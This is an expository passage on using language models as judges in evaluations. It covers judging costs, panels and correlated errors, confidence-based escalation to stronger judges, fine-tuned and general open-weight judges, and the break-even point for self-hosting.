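Judge models are usually much cheaper than people, but the saving depends on how many judgments each item needs. Saha and colleagues use round figures of $5 for a human judgment and 1 cent for a judge call, so judging 10,000 items once each would cost $50,000 with people or $100 with a model. With 30 calls per item, as in the invented evaluation, the model would cost $3,000, and people would be about 17 times as expensive instead of 500 times. A fair comparison would also allow for more than one human rater per item, since people disagree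 too.

People also have to check the judge's ratings, which adds to the cost. Chhabra and colleagues had two experts each review 60 of the support replies, and the judge agreed with them in 84% to 91% of cases, depending on the quality being judged. At $5 per review, those 120 reviews would cost $600, about 90 times the $6.6 that the paper estimates for judging all 469 replies once. If the judge makes 30 calls per item, judging and checking together cost less than one human rating per item once there are more than about 130 items.

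A researcher can spread the cost of checking a judge over later evaluations only while the judge stays the same. If its owner retires or changes the model, users have to pay for a new check, which isn't included in the owner's listed prices.

PaperBench would hardly be practical without a judge model, because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one submission by hand. But the $66 pays only for applying the rubrics. Writing them took several weeks per paper and required help from the papers' original authors. Experts also had to grade a separate set of submissions by hand to test the judge. Starace and colleagues say that their judge is less accurate than an expert, so part of the saving comes from accepting a less accurate grade.

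### Who is priced out

Most researchers can afford a single pass over a small benchmark. Repeated runs, long agent transcripts and leaderboards that compare many systems are harder to afford. Ayyagari's two pilot studies cost about $33 for 3,700 judge calls. The full study needed about 586,000 calls, which would cost around $5,200 at the same average price. Ayyagari works at Google and ran the judges on Google's cloud platform. Yagubyan, an independent researcher, studied the same problem with about 10,000 calls to two small models.

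Costs like these also limit who can check published results. Starace and colleagues tested six models on all 20 papers, three times each. At $66 per submission, regrading those submissions would cost about $24,000, not counting the cost of running the agents. To address this, they released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which assesses only whether the code looks right and costs about $10 per paper to grade. But its scores correlate only weakly with those of the full benchmark (0.48 for o1), so teams that can't afford the full benchmark get less informative results.

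Switching to a cheaper judge can make new scores incomparable with earlier ones, just as replacing a retired judge does. *MeditronFO* (2026) graded HealthBench answers with the open-weight Gemma 4 31B instead of GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient. It gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a higher score at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had reported at high effort, so the researchers did not compare their results with published ones. Using an open-weight judge avoids the owner's per-token charge but still requires hardware.

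Some researchers can cover the bill with API credits, which are prepaid or donated allowances for using a company's models. PaperBench let its agents use an OpenAI account loaded with $1,000, and it reports the cost of its judge in OpenAI credits. OpenAI, whose researchers built PaperBench, issues those credits itself, while an outside team has to buy them or ask for them.

Donated credits pay for research that would otherwise be too expensive, but they also increase the owner's influence. The owner can choose who receives them and which models they cover, and a team with free access to one company's judge has a financial reason to use it. If the study evaluates that company's products, the team also depends on the company for the means to criticise it. Small grants also cover little testing. In the invented evaluation, $1,000 would pay to fully test two of the twenty systems at the GPT-4.1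 price.

A team with enough money may still not get all the calls it needs. Starace and colleagues also wanted to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent, but Anthropic's limits on how fast customers can send requests prevented them from finishing the experiments. A judge model's owner can impose the same kind of limit, and an evaluation with 600,000 calls is far more likely to reach it than one with 1,000.

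## Panels of judges and escalation to stronger ones

Researchers who can't afford an expensive judge, or don't want to rely on a single company's model, commonly use one of two methods. They can use a panel of cheaper judges to evaluate every item and combine the verdicts, or they can start with one cheap judge and escalate an item to a stronger one only when the first has low confidence in its verdict. Either method can reduce costs, but the effect on accuracy depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

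### Three small judges in place of GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using three small models from different companies in place of GPT-4, then the usual judge: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Cohere's open-weight Command R. The researchers worked at Cohere.

The researchers combined the judges' verdicts in two ways. For questions with a reference answer, each judge marked the reply correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. For Arena-Hard, where judges use a five-point scale, they averaged the scores because three judges often fail to produce a majority. For example, scores of 2, 4 and 5 have no majority but average about 3.7.

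The table compares the judges with human raters on three sets of questions (Cohen's kappa) and with Chatbot Arena's human ranking (Kendall's tau).

| Judge | Natural Questions (kappa) | TriviaQA (kappa) | HotpotQA (kappa) | Arena-Hard (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
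| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
| Panel of the three small judges | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every test, but voting contributed little to this on the question sets. Haiku alone also beat GPT-4 on all three sets, and the panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's. Voting helped more with the Arena-Hard ranking. It also meant the researchers didn't have to know which small judge to pick, since the best one varied from test to test.

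GPT-4 judged poorly partly because of its prompt. On Natural Questions, even a program that only searched the reply for the reference answer agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was checking replies against its own knowledge instead of the reference. Telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement with people from a kappa of 0.627 to 0.725.

At 2024 prices, a judge call with 3,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens would have cost 4.2 cents with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.55 cents with all three small judges together, because small models were priced so low.

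A panel also dilutes favouritism, because averaging three scores divides one judge's bias by three if the other two don't share it. On ProactBench, the test of whether chatbots act on implied needs, for example, OpenAI's judge put GPT-5.5 ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B by 7.1 points, but averaging its scores with those from Anthropic's and Moonshot's judges cuts the lead to 0.5 points. A panel of competitors can still disadvantage a company that has no judge on it, as Alibaba doesn't here while three of its rivals do.

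### Nine judges, two effective votes

The argument for voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If voters are right more often than not and err independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time, so the second and third judges add cost without improving accuracy.

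*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent real judges are by testing nine models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. Three of the datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI) concern relations between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Each item in these three had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, judges pick the better of two chatbot answers.

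Kohli recorded whether each judge was right on each item and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 means both judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

A standard formula from survey sampling converts this correlation into a number of effective votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive it from the variance of a panel's average error. If $n$ judges each err with probability $p$, and every two of them have error correlation $\rho$, that variance is

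$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

For $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent judges it would be $p(1-p)/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli uses the same formula, with the average correlation over all pairs of judges as $\rho$. On RewardBench the average was 0.44, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

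| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Vote predicted for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The number of effective votes measures redundancy and does not by itself give the panel's accuracy. Some redundancy is also unavoidable, because hard items are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item carried four to six effective votes on the three text datasets, about twice as many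 as the nine judges did. Kohli treats the annotators as interchangeable, so the estimate leaves out habits that particular people share.

Ambiguous items explain only part of the correlation between the models. On MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed on the label, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

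Kohli tried two other ways of combining the judges' votes, giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's typical errors, but neither closed more than 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy. On MNLI, five judges provided on average 90% of the effective votes of all nine, so a smaller panel would have saved money at little loss.

These results are compatible with the earlier success of panels. On MNLI, the vote was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the average judge, though it barely beat the best one. Finding the best judge requires trusted labels, and the best judge changes with the task, from the open-weight Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A panel is a reasonable choice for someone without labels, as *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues. The paper recommends using three or four models from different families and treating disagreement as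 a warning. It also acknowledges that models with a shared misconception will confidently agree on a wrong answer.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies did not make errors much more independent in Kohli's study. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two judges from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the number of effective votes to 1.93.

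The gap between companies can be much larger on other tasks. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges had to mark the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges gave identical answers for 52 of 57 attempts, while the three main judges, which came from different lines of models, all agreed on only three. Counting the two GPT-6 judges separately would have been close to counting one judge twice. Sampling a single judge repeatedly has the same weakness. Yang, Hou and Yang tested this and found error correlations of 0.66 to 0.97.

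Judges from different families also sometimes err in opposite directions. *AgentJudgeBench* and the four datasets above reward correct verdicts without separating excessive strictness from leniency, but *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) separated the two. It tested five judging methods with GPT-5 mini and with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, then examined the cases in which at least four methods gave the wrong verdict. The judges rejected successful attempts in 30 of 48 such cases with GPT-5 mini, and accepted failed attempts in 71 of 78 with Qwen. A panel could use one family's strictness to offset the other's leniency, though the study did not test this.

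*AgentJudgeBench*, the test of judges on AI agents' plans, is less encouraging. When Verma and colleagues gave the six judges no correct plan to consult, all of them, from the small open-weight GPT-OSS 20B to GPT-5.4, performed about equally well on hard requests. Most results fell between 77% and 82% agreement with the rule-based reference scorer. Agreement varied with the model that wrote the plans, but the six judges were never more than 4.3 percentage points apart on any one model's plans. Combining all six gave 79.5% agreement, no better than the best single judge's 79.8%.

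Combining the judges brought no gain, which is stronger evidence than their similar averages that they failed on the same plans. Verma and colleagues attribute this to shared weaknesses. Their prompt also contributed, because it instructed judges to give full marks by default. When they changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by at most one point for plans from the three strongest models but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. Some errors that seem to come from the judges' shared weaknesses may therefore come from their shared prompt, which is easier to fix.

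A panel can judge better overall than any of its members and still share a specific gap in their knowledge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a panel of five separated right from wrong answers better than any of its members. But with a strict threshold, it rejected ten or eleven of twelve answers about the capitals of former states, much as the single judges had. With a looser threshold, it rejected two or four, while single judges at a comparable setting rejected four to eight.

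Judges can also debate each other. Yang, Hou and Yang had two judges rebut each other for up to three rounds on LLMBar, the set of answer pairs designed to trick judges. The small Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% accuracy when paired with the much stronger GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The researchers hadn't saved the raw replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from argument and how much from how the software handled unreadable verdicts.

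Even a panel whose judges make highly correlated errors makes it harder for one company to control the result. With three judges from three companies and a majority vote, a company that changes its model can alter a verdict only when the other two judges disagree. But the panel depends on every company keeping its model available. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) planned to use four judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to assess coding agents, then lost its only Anthropic judge to an outage. The study went ahead without it, so OpenAI supplied two of the three remaining judges.

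### Requiring a unanimous verdict

A majority vote treats accepting a wrong query and rejecting a right one alike. Someone deciding whether to run a query on a live database may worry much more about the first error, and can require every judge to approve. If three independent judges each accept 30% of wrong queries and 90% of right ones, all three will accept only 2.7% of the wrong queries, but also only 73% of the right ones. Both effects are weaker when the judges make the same errors. If the judges always agreed, the panel would accept the same 30% and 90% as a single judge.

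In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested this rule on database queries. Six open-weight models each wrote one query for each of 82 requests about an online shop. The researchers counted a query as correct only if it returned the same results as a human-written one on ten databases. The same models then judged all 492 queries in every possible committee of one to six members.

Single judges often approved too many wrong queries. Some accepted almost all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best committees of two or three reduced false approvals somewhat while still accepting nearly all the correct queries. Almost all committees of four or five approved few wrong queries, but they also rejected many more correct ones.

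A committee's performance depended on which models were in it as well as how many. Committees with OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models tended to do best, while those with weaker models often ranked near the bottom. The exact rates are uncertain because most of the six models answered nearly every request correctly, leaving few wrong queries to test the judges on.

Ullah and Serwadda ran all the judges on their own hardware, so no company could withdraw them or charge per verdict. They did not measure the cost. Stopping at the first rejection could save some computation, but every judge must still approve each good query, and people then have to review the good queries that the committee rejects. A unanimous committee therefore suits an approval step better than a leaderboard, where rejecting good answers would distort the scores.

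### Accept when confident, escalate when unsure

A panel requires paying for several judges on every item, including the easy ones. Escalation avoids this. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) used JEV, a proprietary model from TypeSafe, as the first judge and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the stronger one. JEV returns only a probability for each possible verdict, with no explanation. It costs about $0.04 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra.

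JEV's confidence is the probability it gives to its preferred verdict. For a pair of answers, the researchers ran JEV in both orders and averaged the results:

$$\bar{p}(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\right]$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that the answer shown first is better. Suppose JEV gives A a probability of 0.96 when A comes first and 0.90 when it comes second. The average is 0.93, so with a threshold of 0.9 the program accepts A. If the second figure were 0.70, the average would be 0.83, and the pair would go to GPT-6. GPT-6 does not see JEV's verdict, and its verdict replaces JEV's.

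Setting the threshold takes trusted labels from the task in question. Both judges score about 100 labelled items, and the researcher works out how much accuracy each possible threshold would lose compared with using GPT-6 for everything. Li and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\bar{d} - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}} \ge -0.02$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in accuracy, $s_d$ its standard deviation across items and $n$ the number of labels. In plain terms, even a pessimistic estimate of the loss must stay within two percentage points. In simulations, a rule that used only the average loss broke this limit in 40–50% of cases, while the cautious rule did so in about 5%.

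The first two rows below come from held-out pairs in benchmarks the team had used during development. The last two come from a live test on new pairs, which used stricter thresholds chosen by the cautious rule.

| Test | Threshold | JEV alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Share escalated | Fee relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
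| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, 400 new pairs | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, 170 new pairs | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Escalation preserved GPT-6's accuracy well, but the saving depended on how good JEV was at the task. Only a quarter of pairs needed GPT-6 on RewardBench, which mostly covers chat, safety and fairly easy reasoning. Across JudgeBench and PPE, which require a judge to work out whether an answer in maths, code or another difficult subject is correct, 74% of pairs went to GPT-6 and the saving was only a quarter.

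JEV's confident errors never reach GPT-6. At the 0.9 threshold, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of the RewardBench pairs it would have accepted and 5.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. On another benchmark, the rate reached 7.9% when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. For prose without a reference text, JEV agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, yet its average confidence was 0.91. Escalating would not have helped much there, since GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels only 56.0% of the time.

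Escalation also can't repair an error that both judges make. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much more overlap in errors among judges applying written criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On JEV's most confident errors, three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek gave the same wrong answer as JEV in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, escalation from JEV never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

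Some of these shared errors may arise because the models and the human raters apply different standards. On most of the tests with graded scales, JEV and the other models gave lower scores than the human raters did, who may have followed conventions that the written criteria did not mention. A second judge that applies the same standard as the first can't bring the scores closer to people's. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that, for tasks like these, escalation mainly saves money.

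### Who decides the hard cases

A stronger judge can have more influence than its share of the items suggests. Suppose two chatbots compete on 1,000 prompts. The cheap judge confidently decides 700 and splits them evenly, 350 to each chatbot. GPT-6 judges the other 300, so it alone determines the winner with less than a third of the verdicts. These are also likely to be close comparisons, where any self-preference could most easily change the result. The company that sells the stronger judge can therefore earn less from an evaluation and still determine its outcome.

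The items that are hardest for a judge are not always the most consequential. A confident mistake about a drug dose could do more harm than an uncertain verdict on writing style. When the hardest items are also the most consequential, escalation concentrates the most important decisions in one company's model. But a confidence threshold may also leave an important decision with the cheaper judge, so an evaluator may want to send certain subjects to a person regardless of confidence.

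Both judges in the system that Li and colleagues tested were proprietary, so users depended on two companies rather than one. If either company replaced its model, users would need to check the threshold again. OpenAI supplied API credits for the study, which used an OpenAI model as the main standard of comparison.

Using an open-weight model as the first judge removes one of the two companies, but the other may still judge most of the items. When Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B locally as the first judge, its confidence was high enough to settle 55% of RewardBench pairs but only 20% of JudgeBench pairs. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a different open model and a strict accuracy requirement, and sent 92% to 100% of items to a hosted proprietary judge. On three of the benchmarks it sent every item, so the open judge had no effect on the verdicts.

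A panel can escalate hard cases to a person instead of a proprietary model. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) describes a system for checking whether chatbot replies comply with regulations. Four small open-weight models run on a laptop, and a person decides when they disagree, so no outside company receives the data or settles the disputes. However, the judges were weak, agreeing with the labels on 49 test cases only 51.5% to 69.1% of the time. Small judges can also agree on a wrong verdict, and then nobody reviews it. Removing the proprietary model from the hard cases therefore requires either a better open-weight judge or more human labour.

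## Open-weight judges as a substitute

A good enough open-weight judge would remove the need to send hard cases to a proprietary one. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep using the same judge indefinitely, examine it, keep private test data on their own machines, and avoid per-call fees. But the judge may still be inaccurate or biased, and someone has to pay for the hardware to run it.

### What downloading the weights secures

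In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) chose open-weight judges for cost and reproducibility. Their main judge was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B that Nvidia had compressed to about four bits per parameter. They name its exact public revision and the software that ran it. Readers need these details because a compressed model can give different verdicts from the original.

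With open weights, users can also read the probability of every possible next word, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't provide, and train the judge further on their own examples. But they can't tell from the weights what data the developer used, so they may find a bias without being able to trace its source.

A judge that never changes can still be consistently wrong. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were consistent but biased. One was the open-weight Qwen 3 8B, which had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, at 19 percentage points away from an even split. Kimi K2.6's generous scores for itself on ProactBench suggest that open-weight judges can also show self-preference.

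### Prometheus and the first open judges

The early open judges were small models fine-tuned for judging. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for not relying on GPT-4 as a judge. Its inner workings were secret, which put fair evaluation under the control of a for-profit company. Users could not control when its version changed. It was also expensive, and they estimated that judging four kinds of model in four sizes on 1,000 items could cost over $2,000.

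The researchers wanted a judge that could apply any criterion a user wrote, such as whether a child could read the answer. They wrote 50 scoring rubrics and had GPT-4 expand these to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20,000 instructions to suit the rubrics and five answers to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on these 100,000 examples to write the feedback first and then the score.

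On 45 rubrics, Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882 and far above GPT-3.5's 0.392. To achieve this, Prometheus needed reference answers worth full marks, which GPT-4 had written.

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, acknowledged that the scores of existing open judges still differed significantly from people's. They trained one copy of a model to score single answers and another to compare pairs, then combined the two sets of weights. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted average:

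$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pair}}$$

The merged judge did both tasks better than a model trained on both kinds of data at once. Correlation with human scores on the FLASK benchmark rose from 0.449 for the first Prometheus to 0.555 for the larger Prometheus 2, compared with 0.679 for GPT-4 Turbo. On pairwise comparisons, the researchers report halving the gap between open judges and GPT-4.

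GPT-4 Turbo wrote the feedback in the pairwise data used to train the Prometheus models, so they depend on OpenAI for training rather than for judging. GPT-4's retirement doesn't affect the finished judges, but they learned their standards largely by imitating GPT-4.

### Good on familiar tests, worse elsewhere

Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, argued that fine-tuned judges looked as good as GPT-4 mainly because their makers had tested them on data much like their training data. They tested four such judges on one another's test sets and on unfamiliar ones. The table shows accuracy or agreement as percentages, except for Prometheus's own test, which uses correlation. Each item in LLMBar's four adversarial sets pairs a correct answer with a wrong one that looks more polished, so guessing would score 50%.

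| Judge | Its own test | GPT-4 Turbo on the same test | Two-turn chats (MT-Bench) | LLMBar adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 82.4 | 84.2 | 48.7 | 23–47 |
| PandaLM 7B | 69.0 | 75.8 | 55.2 | 17–43 |
| Auto-J 13B | 53.6 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 21–47 |
| Prometheus (13B; 7B on LLMBar) | 0.864 | 0.742 | 53.2 | 17–33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | – | 66.9 | 64–77 |

GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's own tests, so a high score on them shows that a judge imitates GPT-4 well. GPT-4 Turbo did better than the open-weight judges on the two tests with human labels.

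New instructions also had little effect on the fine-tuned judges. When Huang, Bu and colleagues prompted Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% with its ordinary prompt. GPT-4 Turbo reached 72.5%. This weakness is serious because users impose their own standards on a judge mainly through the prompt.

The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned general language models into classifiers for one narrow task. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that can't generate text, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, while a 7B language model with the same training scored 82.4%.

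An earlier version of the paper proposed sending GPT-4 Turbo the half of the items on which the fine-tuned judge was least confident. This raised JudgeLM's average across four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 78.9%, but it meant relying on OpenAI again for half the verdicts. The study covers judges from 2023 with at most 13 billion parameters, so later fine-tuned judges may generalise better.

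### How a fixed judge ages

A judge's weights can stay the same while the models it grades improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges trained on weaker models' answers grade those of stronger models. They sorted models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17–26% of a set of competition maths problems on a single try, and a stronger group, which solved 42–50%. They paired correct and incorrect solutions from the same model, trained judges on the weaker group's pairs, and tested them on pairs from both groups.

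All nine judges, built from three base models with three training methods, were less accurate on the stronger group's answers. Ageing may not explain the whole drop, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder for any judge to spot. Retraining each judge on the stronger group and measuring its gain on the same answers is a fairer test of ageing. Every judge improved, and the largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for a judge built on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

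Retraining did little harm to the judges' accuracy on older answers, and some judges improved on those too. A benchmark maintainer could therefore update a judge without making it much worse at grading old models, but would still have to rejudge the old answers to keep all models in one ranking. For two of the three base models, training the old judge further on newer answers worked nearly as well as training a new one from the base model.

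Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions they had seen in training. The experiments on maths and on multiple-choice questions both showed these patterns, but all of those questions have a single right answer. Judges of style or helpfulness may become outdated in a different way.

### General open-weight models in 2026

Researchers can now use general open-weight models as judges without fine-tuning them. Eight of the 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues had open weights. The table compares four of them with three proprietary judges by rank among the 21 and by kappa against the reference labels. MT-Bench and RewardBench mostly reflect preferences, while JudgeBench tests for correctness.

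| Judge | Weights | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 1st (0.511) | 2nd (0.841) | 1st (0.898) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Proprietary | 2nd (0.489) | 1st (0.875) | 4th (0.879) |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 8th (0.451) | 18th (0.309) | 18th (0.745) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 6th (0.461) | 4th (0.720) | 7th (0.873) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Open | 12th (0.441) | 6th (0.687) | 3rd (0.880) |
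| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 3rd (0.486) | 13th (0.545) | 12th (0.826) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 5th (0.465) | 20th (0.283) | 17th (0.769) |

GPT-OSS 120B came third on RewardBench, nearly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whose input tokens cost 33 times as much. On JudgeBench it beat every proprietary OpenAI model in the study. It may have had an advantage, because Norman and colleagues switched off or limited reasoning in most of the models that reason before answering but list no such setting for GPT-OSS 120B.

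The best proprietary judges kept a clear lead on JudgeBench, the hardest test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had kappas above 0.84, while the best open-weight judge, Kimi K2.5, had 0.72.

Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, though the paper's abstract gives the drop as 14 places, not the 15 shown in its table. The MT-Bench rank was not strong evidence, because all 21 judges scored similarly there and Llama's kappa was only 0.024 above 12th-placed GPT-OSS 120B's. On JudgeBench, GPT-OSS led Llama by 0.40. GPT-4o fell ten places between the same two tests, so proprietary judges can also drop sharply.

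A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing a substitute. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, which tested 11 open-weight and proprietary models on 20 datasets. The models' reliability varied greatly with the property being judged, the expertise of the human raters and whether a person or a model had written the text.

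### Searching for a better design

A judge's prompt and settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) searched 4,480 judge designs, made by combining seven open-weight models, four temperatures, 80 prompts and the choice of judging each pair in one order or both.

To save money, the researchers tested every design on only 400 human-labelled comparisons, then the best 1,200 designs on 1,200 comparisons, and finally the best 400 on all 3,548. At each stage they favoured designs that were accurate for their cost. The search cost about $2,000, and they estimate that testing as many judges by the method of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard would have cost about $2 million.

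The most successful prompts asked for a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers. Results improved when the judge saw the answers in both orders and got worse at higher temperatures. Asking the judge to explain its choice or write its own answer first made it less accurate, although this may not hold for newer models that reason by default. The researchers then compared the best small, medium and large designs with judges based on OpenAI's models.

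| Test | Small (under 10B) | Medium (up to 32B) | Large (up to 72B) | OpenAI-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena voters | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.50 (GPT-4o mini) |
| Agreement with people on PandaLM's test | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.67 (GPT-4) |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.90 (GPT-4 Turbo) |
| Cost per 1,000 verdicts | $0.21 | $0.48 | $0.48 | $1.20 (GPT-4o mini) or $50 (GPT-4 Turbo) |

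The tuned judges are much cheaper, but the evidence that they are more accurate is mixed. None beat GPT-4o mini at predicting individual votes. Only the medium judge had a higher rank correlation than GPT-4 Turbo, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The lead on PandaLM's test is also less impressive given that Huang, Bu and colleagues measured 76% there for GPT-4 Turbo. Overall, a careful search appears to have produced open-weight judges about as good as OpenAI's older ones for a small fraction of the price.

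The same experiments support the objection to fine-tuned judges. A program that always picks the longer answer agreed with Chatbot Arena's voters 42% of the time. JudgeLM 7B did no better, and PandaLM 7B agreed only 38% of the time. Both also cost more per verdict than the tuned general models. Salinas and colleagues caution that their search did not check for most biases, so it could have selected judges that favor style over substance.

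### When self-hosting beats an API

An API customer pays per token, while someone who hosts a judge pays for hardware by the hour, busy or not. Suppose $G$ GPUs, the chips that run the model, cost $h$ dollars an hour each and can together handle $R$ judge calls an hour. If the share of that capacity in use is $u$, one call costs

$$c_{\text{self}} = \frac{G\,h}{u\,R}$$

Self-hosting is cheaper than an API that charges $c$ per call when utilisation is above

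$$u^* = \frac{G\,h}{R\,c}$$

Schmidt and colleagues ran their main judge on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. As an illustration, if each GPU rents for $5 an hour and the eight together handle five calls a second, or 18,000 an hour, the server costs $40 an hour, or 0.22 cents per call at full load. This assumes that each call has 3,000 input and 400 output tokens, like the technical-support call in the earlier cost examples. The prices for the two hosted open-weight models come from Norman and colleagues' list for April 2026.

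| API judge | Price per call | Calls per hour to break even | Utilisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 cent | 4,000 | 22% |
| Kimi K2.5, hosted | 0.30 cents | 13,300 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.11 cents | 36,400 | Impossible |
| GPT-OSS 120B, hosted | 0.07 cents | 58,000 | Impossible |

On these assumptions, the server is easily cheaper than an expensive proprietary judge but can never be cheaper than a cheap API. Throughput affects the cost per call as much as the rental price does. If the open-weight judge reasoned at length and handled only one call a second, even a fully busy server would cost more per call than GPT-6.1 Sol does in the table, though a proprietary judge that reasoned as much would also cost more.

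The result changes with a smaller model such as GPT-OSS 120B, which takes up roughly 60 gigabytes at about four bits per parameter and so fits on one 80-gigabyte H100, an older Nvidia GPU. If that GPU rents for $2.50 an hour and handles two calls a second, self-hosting becomes cheaper than calling GPT-6.1 Sol once the GPU is 3.5% utilised, and cheaper than calling a hosted copy of GPT-OSS 120B at about 50%.

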